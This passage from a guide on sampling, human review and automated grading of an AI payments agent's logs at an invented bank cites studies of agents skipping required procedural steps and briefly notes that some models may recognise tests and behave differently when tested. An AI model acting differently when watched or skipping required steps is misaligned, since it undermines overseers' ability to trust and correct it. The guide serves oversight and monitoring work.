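Weighting also lets a bank include some of its targeted reviews in the overall estimate. If reviewers read every run that raised an alert, those runs form their own stratum, and each has a weight of one. In the earlier example, adding the 60 faulty runs with alerts to the estimated 117 without would give 177, or about 1.5%. The bank can't include runs that a reviewer picked on a hunch, because their chance of selection is unknown.

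### How often to draw a sample

Suppose a fault starts on the first day of the example month and affects 5% of runs. If the bank draws one sample of 300 runs at the end of the month, reviewers will almost certainly find the fault, but by then it will have affected about 600 runs.

If the bank draws 75 runs at the end of each week, the first sample has a 98% chance of including at least one faulty run, and only about 150 runs will have been affected by then. Both schedules require 300 reviews a month, which take 50 hours at ten minutes each.

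The bank could also read 15 runs on each of 20 working days. The fault affects about 30 runs a day, and reviewers would have a 54% chance of finding it on the first day and a 95% chance within four days. For a 95% chance within two days, they would need to read about 30 runs a day, which would double the monthly total to 600.

These figures assume that reviewers finish each sample on the day they receive it. If a weekly sample waits a week in a queue, another 150 runs go wrong in the meantime. A bank should measure the time from a run to its review, including any wait in the queue.

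Reviewing smaller samples more often finds common faults sooner, but it doesn't make rare ones easier to find. A fault in 0.1% of runs has a 7% chance of appearing in a weekly sample of 75. Over four weeks the chance is 26%, the same as for one monthly sample of 300.

A single week with no faults found is also weak evidence, since the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The bank can use the weekly results to catch large faults early, and combine four weeks of results to estimate the monthly rate if the agent hasn't changed during that time.

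### Charts for slow drift

A fault that appears suddenly in 5% of runs is fairly easy to notice. A gradual decline is harder to notice, for example when customers send more and more addresses in a format that the agent handles badly.

Factories have used *control charts* for problems like this since the 1920s. To use one, the bank plots the number of deviations in each weekly sample and sets a limit well above the usual level. Suppose the example agent's usual deviation rate is 2%. A weekly sample of 75 contains 1.5 deviations on average, with a standard deviation of √(75 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 1.2. The customary limit is three standard deviations above the average, or about 5.1, so a week with six or more deviations exceeds it.

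That limit rarely gives a false alarm. If the rate stays at 2%, six or more deviations occur in about one week in 250. But if the rate doubles to 4%, the average is still only three deviations a week, and the chart has just an 8% chance of signalling in any given week. It would take more than 12 weeks, on average, to signal the increase.

The trouble is that a control chart judges each week separately, so three slightly bad weeks in a row count for nothing. A *cumulative-sum chart* keeps a running total instead. Each week the bank adds the number of deviations and subtracts a fixed allowance, and the total never goes below zero:

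new total = max(0, old total + deviations this week − allowance)

The allowance should be between the usual number of deviations (1.5) and the number that the bank wants to detect (3). With an allowance of two and a signal at a total of six, the chart might look like this:

| Week (invented) | Deviations in 75 runs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
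| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 6: signal |

No week had more than four deviations, so the control chart would not have raised an alarm. With these settings, the cumulative-sum chart detects a rise from 2% to 4% in about six weeks on average, half the time the control chart takes. But it raises slightly more false alarms, about one every 190 weeks.

Six weeks is still a long time. By then, about 720 runs would contain a deviation, twice the usual number. A bank that couldn't accept this would have to read more runs each week.

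Both charts compare the agent with its own past. If its usual rate was 6% when the bank started the chart, 6% will continue to look normal, so the bank also needs a tolerable deviation rate. The mix of payments in the sample also has to stay the same. If reviewers read more payments from the middle band, the count will rise even though the agent hasn't changed. A bank with a stratified sample can avoid this by keeping a separate chart for each band.

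### When to draw an extra sample

The bank shouldn't wait for the next scheduled sample when it has reason to think the agent's behaviour has changed. New York's rules on transaction monitoring already reflect this idea by calling for tests of a monitoring programme both before and after implementation (Recor, 2021, *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations*). The first days of real work include cases that nobody thought to test before launch.

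The sample should come from the runs that the change could affect. A new model or new instructions could affect any run, so the sample should come from all runs. After a new tool is added, it should come from the runs that used the tool. If the invented bank raises the limit on payments its agent can release without approval from $10,000 to $25,000, the extra sample should come from payments between those amounts. A sample from all payments would include very few of them.

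A change in customers is easier to miss because the agent itself hasn't changed. Suppose the bank buys a competitor whose customers often pay suppliers in countries that the agent has rarely handled. To notice such changes, the bank can count each week's runs by country, currency and payment type, then read extra runs from any group that suddenly grows. Examiners also take such changes into account when they check a bank's anti-money-laundering work. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the shared procedures of US bank supervisors, lists recent mergers and acquisitions, weaknesses in the bank's monitoring systems and earlier findings among the factors that should determine the size and selection of a sample.

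An extra sample can be fairly small if the bank draws it early. If the invented bank reads 60 of the 600 runs from the first day after a change, it has a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of that day's runs. About 30 runs would have gone wrong by then, and reading the sample would take ten hours.

Reviewing 60 runs after every change may be impossible. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) says that agents in production often need adjustments every couple of days. At that pace, the invented bank would make about 14 changes a month and need 840 reviews, nearly three times its normal sample. It would be better to release minor changes together at the start of each week, so that the ordinary weekly sample covers a single version. The bank can then save extra samples for changes it has listed in advance as material.

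### What review costs

The ten minutes per log in the invented example is an assumption that a bank should replace with its own measurements. Jarmak recommends recording how long reviewers take to obtain the evidence and which tools and permissions they need. If a reviewer spends half of the ten minutes finding the screening record in another system, the easiest way to review more runs is to display that record beside the log.

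According to a widely cited McKinsey finding, human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company MongoDB, cites this finding. ANI's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* quotes the same range from a later McKinsey report.

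The range appears in *Where AI agents pay off*, where McKinsey gives no sample, method or named bank for it. McKinsey writes that tokens, the units of text by which suppliers charge for language models, "frequently" represent 20% to 25% of variable costs, with oversight at 70% to 75%. Both later versions omit "frequently", which makes the claim less cautious. The percentages leave out fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance, and McKinsey doesn't separate approval before an action from review afterwards. A bank can take the range as a sign that people may cost more than computing, but not as a benchmark for its review budget.

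Other numbers in the same article allow a rough check on the ten minutes. McKinsey estimates that using an agent to onboard 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and that onboarding 5,000 costs $15,000 to $20,000, so each extra customer costs about $2. McKinsey also expects experts to review 10% to 20% of onboarding runs. If each customer takes one run and oversight is 70% to 75% of the $2, each review costs about $7 to $15. At an invented $60 an hour for staff, that pays for 7 to 15 minutes. The calculation combines figures for different tasks, so it shows only that ten minutes is plausible.

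At the invented bank, reviewing 10% to 20% of runs would mean reading 1,200 to 2,400 logs a month, which would take 200 to 400 hours. According to ANI, the later McKinsey report lists switching from checking every output to reviewing samples among measures that together could cut costs by more than half. The report also warns that regulated banks should treat the switch as a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency.

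*Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* (Bautzer) reports a McKinsey estimate that spending on tokens could reach 20% of banks' total labour costs. As that spending grows, oversight's share of total costs may fall even if reviewers work just as many hours. A bank should therefore plan its review in hours, not as a percentage of costs.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Reviewers' time is limited, so the bank will have to choose which logs they read, but it shouldn't let current staffing decide how many. U.S. Bank did something close to this with its alerts. For much of the period it had only 25 to 30 investigators, and FinCEN quotes an employee's note that the number of alerts worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". According to BankersOnline, regulators have taken enforcement action where available staff determined the results of testing.

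The hypothetical bank should first decide which faults it wants to find, then calculate how many hours of review that would take. If it can't spare that many hours, it can narrow what the agent may do, or record which faults it is likely to miss and have a senior manager accept that risk.

Suppose the bank settles on 500 reviews a month, which take about 83 hours, or roughly half of one person's time. It could divide them like this:

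| Runs to review | Number a month (invented) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of payments under $10,000 | 200 | Unknown faults in most of the work |
| Random sample of payments from $10,000 to $250,000 | 100 | Value |
| Every payment above $250,000 | 100 | Value |
| Payments under $10,000 to recipients the customer has never paid before | 40 | Reversibility |
| Reserve for changes and unfamiliar cases | 60 | Novelty |

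The 1,000 larger payments get 200 reviews, as many as the random sample of the 11,000 small ones, because each is worth more. The bank reviews the 40 payments to new recipients because mistakes in them may be harder to reverse. A regular supplier who is overpaid can deduct the excess from next month's invoice, but a new recipient may keep it. The reserve is enough for one extra sample after a change. If nothing changes, the bank can use it to review a group that has recently grown.

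Jarmak lists reversibility, novelty and the likely consequences of an error among the factors that should guide human attention, and warns against hiding them in an unexplained risk score. If a table lists each factor on its own line, a manager can see what the bank gives up by cutting any one of them.

Even if reviewers find no deviations in 200 randomly chosen small payments, up to about 1.5% of all such payments, or 165 a month, could still contain one. Reviewing only 100 would save 17 hours but double that limit to 3%. Random samples are the most tempting to cut because most of the runs in them have nothing wrong.

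The bank should also adjust how it divides the reviews as results come in. If the middle band keeps showing deviations in 5% of runs, the bank might move the 40 reviews of new recipients there for a few months. Each reviewed run in that band would then represent about 6.4 runs instead of nine, so the bank would have to update the weights.

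## How people and automated graders judge a run

A random sample of 300 runs has a 95% chance of including a fault that affects 1% of runs, but a reviewer still has to notice it. People and automated graders both miss many errors. Doing the review steps in a careful order should reduce these misses, and a bank can measure how many remain.

### The order of work for one review

What a reviewer reads first can influence the verdict. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises research on two causes. *Anchoring* makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. *Automation bias* leads people to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

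In another invented run, a $6,200 payment has stopped because the recipient's address ends in "Victoria" with no country. The agent looks up "Victoria", gets Australia, sets the country code to AU and releases the payment. But the recipient's bank is in Canada, where Victoria is the capital of British Columbia.

The reviewer first reads the stopped payment, the customer's instructions and the checklist in force that day. The review software should hide the agent's edits and case note at this stage. The reviewer then decides on the right correction and writes it down. Here the location of the recipient's bank points to Canada.

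The same order works for other agents. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent that closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades and documents its reasons. A reviewer should look at the trades before reading those reasons.

Next, the reviewer opens the rest of the log and checks each item against the evidence. The agent wrote in its note that the lookup confirmed the country, and the log does contain a lookup that returned Australia. A reviewer who started with the note could easily pass item 3, which requires a source for the correction, but one who has already written "Canada" has a reason to look further. The most useful checks are those whose results would differ if the agent were wrong. Confirming that a lookup took place is not such a check, because the log contains the lookup whether or not the agent was right.

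The reviewer then repeats one key step independently, usually the one that most affects where the money goes. Searching for "Victoria" alone would return Australia again, so the reviewer should search with the full address and the bank's location. The reviewer has to do this in a read-only system so that nobody pays the supplier twice.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which repeating a step would have helped. An agent ordering food online logged that it had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The person supervising the agent believed the log. Opening the cart would have revealed the mistake.

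Finally, the reviewer records a mark for each item, the log entry that supports it, the repeated step and its result, and the time taken. The reviewer also records their first opinion, even if it turns out to be wrong. Sometimes the agent has found a customer record that the reviewer overlooked, so a disagreement counts as a deviation only if the evidence supports it.

### How often people miss errors

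*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge a coding agent's work. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, to complete with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a mistake that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect, a mistake that the checks didn't catch, in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

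Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They often ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners caught 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

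The participants were working with the agent on code, so a bank can't assume that its own reviewers would catch 39%. A checklist should help them by specifying what to look for. But a third of the tasks had a silent defect, while a bank's reviewer might see one bad log in a hundred. Experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Patrick Hall of George Washington University expects the same of bank staff, saying in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that "your brain will tune out" if nothing is ever wrong.

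In a survey of 230 US bank professionals reported by American Banker, 34% chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, making it the most common answer.

A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. In the last of three studies, each with 12 participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their accuracy was not meaningfully better, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A bank that puts a neat summary above each log might therefore speed up reviews without improving them.

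People also take shortcuts when work piles up. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, mostly from one company, and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. A payments reviewer could make the same mistake with a "valid" result from the country-code service, since AU is a valid code even when it is the wrong country.

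### What missed errors cost

*Reviewer sensitivity* is the share of real deviations that a reviewer notices in the runs reviewed. If it is *s*, and a fault affects a share *p* of all runs, each randomly chosen run leads to a finding with probability *s* × *p*. The chance of at least one finding in *n* runs is then:

1 − (1 − *s* × *p*)^*n*

Suppose the invented bank's reviewers notice 70% of deviations. Their chance of finding a fault that occurs in 1% of runs, after reading 300 runs, falls from 95% to 88%. To get back to 95%, they would have to read 427 runs, which takes about 21 more hours a month at ten minutes each. If they noticed only 39%, as in the programming study, their chance with 300 runs would be 69%.

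A clean sample is less reassuring when reviewers miss deviations. If reviewers catch every deviation, finding none in 300 runs puts the upper limit on the true deviation rate at 1%. If they catch only 70% of deviations, the limit rises to about 1.4%, because they may have passed a few bad runs.

### Seeded errors, rotation and workload

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that the bank places among the runs under review to test whether reviewers catch it. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, recommends doing this periodically and sharing the results anonymously with the whole team.

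A staff member makes a seeded log by copying a clean log and adding an error, for example by moving the sanctions screening to before the last edit. The copy goes into the review queue at a random position. Reviewers should know that the bank seeds errors but not which logs contain them. The bank has to leave seeded logs out of the agent's deviation rate and reveal each one before anybody contacts a customer about it.

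If the invented bank seeds 20 logs in a month and reviewers catch 14, the estimated sensitivity is 70%, but with so few logs the true figure could be from 46% to 88%. After three months with the same result, the range narrows to about 57% to 81%. Reading the 20 extra logs takes a little over three hours a month.

Seeding also makes errors less rare. If 1% of real runs contain a deviation, 300 sampled logs include about three. Adding 20 seeded logs raises the rate to about one in 14, which may keep reviewers more alert. They may also do better in seeded months than in others, so the bank should seed every month.

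Seeded errors should be spread out. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of a warning fades quickly and that ten seeded errors on Monday morning would do little to improve Thursday's reviews.

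An unrealistic seeded error will make reviewers look better than they are. If someone changes the amount of a payment but leaves the old amount in the case note, the mismatch reveals the error. The agent's real mistakes may not contain such a mismatch. The best seeds are copies of deviations that reviewers missed in the past, with the names and amounts changed throughout.

Coney also suggests rotating reviews among teams, because familiarity makes reviewers complacent, and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for errors that other reviewers missed. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation, along with training to recognise fatigue. These suggestions are reasonable, but a bank should test them with its own seeded errors. Assigning logs to reviewers at random also helps. If one person then records far fewer deviations than the others over several months, the difference probably comes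 from how that person reviews rather than from easier logs.

The bank can also use seeded errors to decide how many logs a person should review in a day. It could start with a limit of, say, 25 logs per person, about four hours of reading, and compare the share of seeded errors caught early in the day with the share caught late. If reviewers catch a much smaller share late in the day, the bank should lower the limit.

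Time per log is a weaker guide. Participants in the programming study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the difference may be time spent fixing the defect after finding it. Mouse and keyboard activity is no better, because people who resolved defects spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps reading instead.

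### Double review and agreement

In double review, two people read the same log separately. If each notices 70% of deviations and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so together they notice 91%. For a fault that occurs in 1% of runs, double review of 300 runs raises the chance of finding it from 88% to 94%, but takes 600 readings. If the reviewers read 600 different logs instead, the chance is over 98%. Double review is therefore a poor way to search for faults. It is more useful for the largest payments, where missing a single error is expensive, and for a small random share of the rest, to check whether reviewers apply the checklist in the same way.

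Suppose two reviewers at the invented bank both read the same 200 logs:

| | Second reviewer: deviation | Second reviewer: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: deviation | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| First reviewer: pass | 6 | 180 | 186 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

The two reviewers agree on 188 of the 200 logs, or 94%. That rate is less impressive than it looks because most of the agreement comes from logs with nothing wrong. Each reviewer recorded a deviation in 7% of logs. If they had assigned those marks at random, they would still have agreed on 87% of the logs, with about 173 that both passed and about one in which both marked a deviation.

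*Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.54

A value of 0.54 is moderate at best. The table shows why, since the reviewers between them recorded deviations in 20 logs but agreed on only eight of those.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common deviations are. If the reviewers had disagreed on the same 12 logs but half of all logs had contained deviations, kappa would have been 0.88. In the extreme case Jarmak describes, two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time, and kappa is undefined because the formula divides by zero. A bank should report the whole table alongside either figure.

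The table also gives a second estimate of sensitivity. Each reviewer caught eight of the 14 deviations that the other recorded, or 57%. If all the recorded deviations are real and the reviewers' misses are independent, the 200 logs contain about 24 or 25 deviations (14 × 14 ÷ 8), including four or five that both reviewers missed. The true number is probably higher, because deviations that are hard for one reviewer to see are often hard for the other.

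When careful reviewers disagree, it can be mostly because one of them missed something. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people separately label 80 conversations between customers and an agent that takes food and drink orders. The two agreed on 90% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had found a real defect that the other had missed.

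After both reviewers have recorded their marks, they should discuss each disagreement and settle on a final mark, but the bank should keep the original marks to calculate agreement. If most disagreements concern one checklist item, the bank should rewrite that item.

### What automated graders can do

A language model used as an automated grader is most useful for checklist items that depend on meaning, such as whether the evidence supports the chosen country. The model receives the log and the checklist item and returns a verdict, preferably citing the log entry that supports it.

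In some tests, automated graders agree closely with people. *iPrefBench* (2026) compared a grader's verdicts with human labels on 100 runs by agents that operate mobile phones, and found 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.94. In *ParaAgent* (2026), agreement ranged from 81% to 89% depending on the question. For comparison, pairs of human annotators in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) agreed on whether a run had succeeded 88.4% of the time.

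A high agreement rate can hide the bad runs that a grader misses, whether the grader is a person or a program. *AgentLTL* compared a language model with a rule-based check on whether tool results supported an agent's answers. Over 1,917 runs, the two agreed 77.6% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. A bank also needs to know the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of bad runs it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of good runs it passes.

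#### What the grader gets to see

A grader that sees only the result will miss procedural faults. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 agent runs with perfect outcome scores and found that 48 broke at least one procedural rule. Not every violation matters, since the rules covered small points such as sending text to the user and calling a tool in the same message.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested graders on 400 runs of a simulated refund desk, of which 100 were correct and 300 had one planted fault each. Some of the faults were refunds issued without the required eligibility check, much like a payment made without fresh screening. One grader saw only the customer's request and the final reply. For the four fault types that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not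 distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

When Mohammadi gave the same model the whole log and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at detecting promises the agent invented in its reply. Of the four such promises, it flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 cases. A smaller model flagged almost everything, including all 100 correct runs. Both models are small enough to run on a single workstation, so a leading model might do better.

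A grader also needs access to evidence outside the text it is judging. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI reviewer check drafts against company financial statements. Without lookups, the reviewer caught none of the seeded errors. It caught 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

#### Findings that go nowhere

The agent that Zhang and colleagues studied already had a built-in grader and a pass-or-fail gate. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the gate passed all of them, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In another batch, people found nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two.

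The grader detected more problems than these results suggest. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Most of the notes concerned cart contents or orders that customers had tried to confirm, but the grader could score only intent, personalisation and "brand voice". It filed 113 of 114 such notes under brand voice. The gate did not use the grader's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

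A bank could make the same mistake by asking a grader for one overall quality score. The bank should ask for a verdict on each checklist item and make sure every failed item reaches a person. The 23 defects came from one company's product and from test conversations that overrepresented difficult cases, so the numbers may not apply to payments.

### Correcting a grader's counts

The share of runs that a grader flags is not the share that are bad. Some flags are false alarms, and some bad runs get no flag. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists have used for screening tests since 1978:

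true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader reads all 12,000 of the invented month's runs and flags 3% of them, or 360. It has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.3%, less than half of the flagged rate. The formula implies these counts:

| | Bad runs | Good runs | Total |
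|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 123 | 237 | 360 |
| Passed | 31 | 11,609 | 11,640 |
| Total | 154 | 11,846 | 12,000 |

The grader correctly passes 98% of good runs, but good runs are so much more common than bad ones that only about a third of its flags are right. It has also passed about 31 bad runs.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 99%, the same 360 flags would imply a true rate of 2.5%. At 97% they would imply zero, and at 96% an impossible negative rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports three of four corrected rates below zero on one dataset, where the specificity was estimated from only three human labels.

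Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that accounts for these uncertainties. If the invented bank measured specificity on 400 good runs and sensitivity on 50 bad ones, the interval for the true deviation rate would be zero to about 2.9%. If people instead read 450 random runs without a grader and found deviations in six, the interval would be 0.5% to 2.9%. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected grader can do better than human review alone, but only under some conditions. The bank's grader has a false-alarm rate of 2%, which is higher than the deviation rate it is supposed to measure.

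Sensitivity is hard to measure because a random sample contains few bad runs. Jarmak gives the example of 100 labelled cases with only two defects, where one miss lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Seeded errors can supply more bad runs for testing the grader, as they do for testing human reviewers.

### Whether grading every run makes sampling unnecessary

There is a good case for grading every run. A fault that affects 12 of the 12,000 runs has only a 26% chance of appearing in a random sample of 300. An automated grader with 80% sensitivity, checking every run, would flag about ten of the 12 and could do so on the same day. Boredom doesn't affect it, so its accuracy shouldn't fall when errors are rare.

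This calculation assumes that the grader misses runs at random, but it may miss every run of a certain kind. Mohammadi's grader came close to this, missing three of the four invented promises. If the 12 bad runs all share a fault that the grader can't detect, it will pass all of them, along with any later runs that have the same fault.

As with alerts, people can't tell from the flags alone how many bad runs the grader missed. Suppose they read all 360 flagged runs and confirm that 123 are bad. If the grader's sensitivity is 80%, it has missed about 31 others. If its sensitivity is 40%, it has missed about 185, but the flagged runs look the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction formula doesn't help when a grader flags nothing, because there are no flags to adjust. They conclude that automated grading belongs under human review and shouldn't replace it.

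People have to read a random sample of the runs that the grader passed to tell the two cases apart. In a sample of 300 from the 11,640 passed runs, they would expect to find about one bad run if the passed runs include 31 bad ones, and about five if they include 185. If they find none, the upper limit on bad runs among those passed is 1%, or about 116. Adding the 123 confirmed cases gives a total of between 123 and about 240 bad runs, or 1% to 2% of the month. This estimate doesn't need the correction formula, but it assumes that reviewers notice the faults in the logs they read, and it misses any faults the logs don't record.

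Those reviewers shouldn't know which runs the grader flagged. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the grader's verdict, which may have influenced the labels. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) avoided this by having three experts separately label 100 randomly selected runs with the same information the grader had, but without seeing its verdicts. A bank can hide the verdicts by mixing flagged and passed logs in one unmarked queue.

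Reviewing the 360 flagged runs and 300 passed runs at ten minutes each would take 110 hours, more than twice as long as reviewing the original sample of 300. About 40 of those hours would be spent on false alarms. Grading every run automatically can therefore create more work for people, at least until the grader improves. The amount of extra work is hard to predict from accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's.

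In return for the extra time, the bank finds about 123 bad runs instead of the three or four in a random sample of 300, and can correct each of them. As results accumulate, it may be able to read fewer passed runs each month, but it can't stop reading them, because a grader's accuracy can change when the agent does. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same grader mark biology answers from two different models. The grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. If the invented bank replaces the model inside its agent, it has to measure the grader again, even if the grader hasn't changed.

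## What sampling finds and what it misses

Reviewers can find only what is in the sample and the logs, even if they notice every deviation there. A fault that is rare, spread across several runs or absent from the logs can last for months despite careful review. The table compares seven kinds of fault at the invented bank, assuming that the bank reviews 75 randomly chosen runs a week, or 300 a month, and that reviewers notice every deviation in them.

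| Fault | Example (invented) | Does the random sample find it? | How soon | Other control needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step skipped often | No duplicate search in 10% of runs | Almost certainly | First week | A program that checks every log |
| Gradual drift | Deviation rate rises from 2% to 4% | Yes, with a cumulative-sum chart | About six weeks | The same test payments, repeated weekly |
| Errors in one customer group | 36 faulty runs among one group's 120 | 60% chance in a month | One to two months | A separate sample of the group |
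| Single large loss | One misdirected payment | 2.5% chance | After the money has left | Checks before release |
| Pattern across many runs | Six payments to one fraudster's account | Under 1% chance of including two of them | Possibly never | A program that searches all runs together |
| Action absent from the log | A release that the agent's software didn't record | No | Never | Matching against the payment ledger |
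| Correct steps, wrong outcome | A payment based on an outdated customer record | Rarely | When a complaint or returned payment arrives | Follow-up on outcomes |

### Steps that agents skip often

Sampling works best on common faults. If the agent skips the duplicate search in 10% of its runs, the first weekly sample will almost certainly include one of those runs, but by then about 300 runs will have skipped it. A program that checks every log would find the same omission within hours.

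Tests suggest that agents often leave out required steps. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 120 simulated customer-service tasks in banking, insurance and four other regulated fields. The agents reached the right result in 69.3% of 840 runs, but they reached it and followed the required process in only 13.8% of all runs. About 80% of the runs with the right result therefore broke at least one procedural rule.

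In one banking example, a customer disputes a transaction they didn't authorise. Under US rules, a bank that wants written confirmation of the dispute must tell the customer so, and give the address to send it to, when the customer first reports it. An agent can file the dispute correctly without mentioning either, and the dispute record will look the same as if it had. In the benchmark, one failed requirement of any severity failed the whole run, and a failure doesn't establish that a real bank would have broken the law.

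*Beyond Task Completion* (2026), another study of customer-service agents, found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of successful runs on tau-bench, a widely used test, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026).

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, found much lower rates. Four language models handled 3,120 short conversations with customers of a simulated retail bank. The agents did or said something forbidden in 6.4% to 11.5% of conversations, depending on the software around the model. With a standard set-up, they failed to take a required action in another 1.6%. These rates are lower partly because the two studies measure different things. An agent that left out a required notice would fail *CXBench*, whereas Huyut defines a violation as something the bank's manual prohibits.

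The kinds of mistake also differed. The simulated bank's agents hardly ever broke rules about the order of steps, such as checking a customer's identity before disclosing anything. Most failures involved counting dates, for example to decide whether a customer was still within the 14-day window for withdrawing from a loan. A bank that designed its review around skipped steps could miss these date errors.

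#### Consistency over repeated attempts

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. *PolicyGuard* uses the share of tasks that an agent completes in all four of four attempts, which helps distinguish the two cases. An agent that succeeds in 90% of attempts will complete about 66% of tasks all four times if it fails at random (0.9^4), but 90% if it always fails the same tenth of the tasks.

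If a failure always affects the same kind of payment, the bank can probably trace the cause from one case. Random failures are harder to trace because the agent may handle the same payment correctly when someone tries to reproduce the mistake.

Neither *CXBench* nor the simulated bank measures consistency across repeated runs. Yu and colleagues report one run for each model and task, and Huyut used settings meant to make the models' output repeatable. A bank can measure this itself by replaying, say, 50 sampled payments four times each in a test system that can't release money.

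### How far test results carry over to live work

Fairly small changes to a test can affect its results a lot. In the first version of Huyut's test, agents handled 97.3% to 100% of cases correctly, depending on the set-up. The second version had a longer manual, calendar dates instead of day counts, some combined requests and a follow-up message from each customer. The same models in the same set-ups then handled 87.3% to 92.1% of cases correctly.

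The software around the model also affected accuracy. One model was right in 93.6% of cases when a second copy of it reviewed each action, but in only 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of being given the whole manual. A supplier's test result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate an agent will be when the bank has connected it to the bank's own tools and instructions.

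Live work could be easier or harder than a test. The simulated cases deliberately included loans signed 13, 14 and 15 days earlier, while many real requests are not close to a deadline. The models were moderate in size and ran with reasoning mode off, so stronger ones may do better. But tests often leave out conditions that cause trouble in practice, such as tools that time out. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered qualities such as security, performance and resilience, and most of those tests were about security.

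Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4) that some models can recognise a test, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently when tested. The report, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops with over 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It collects practitioners' difficulties but does not measure how often monitoring fails.

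Many of these difficulties are basic. Participants had no settled view on how often an organisation should monitor a system or how to divide the work between software and people. They struggled to hire experts and to keep human checks going as a system gained users. Some complained that nobody had set out what to do once monitoring detects an anomaly.

Hsu and colleagues recommend that every test result state how closely the test matched the real deployment, including its tools, data, permissions and failure conditions. A bank can use published tests to decide what its reviewers should look for, such as mistakes with dates, but not to estimate how often its own agent fails.

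### Gradual drift

Even a cumulative-sum chart takes about six weeks to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift and the burden of tracking a system long term among the barriers to monitoring. They also describe choosing a baseline, and deciding how far results may depart from it, as a gap in current practice.

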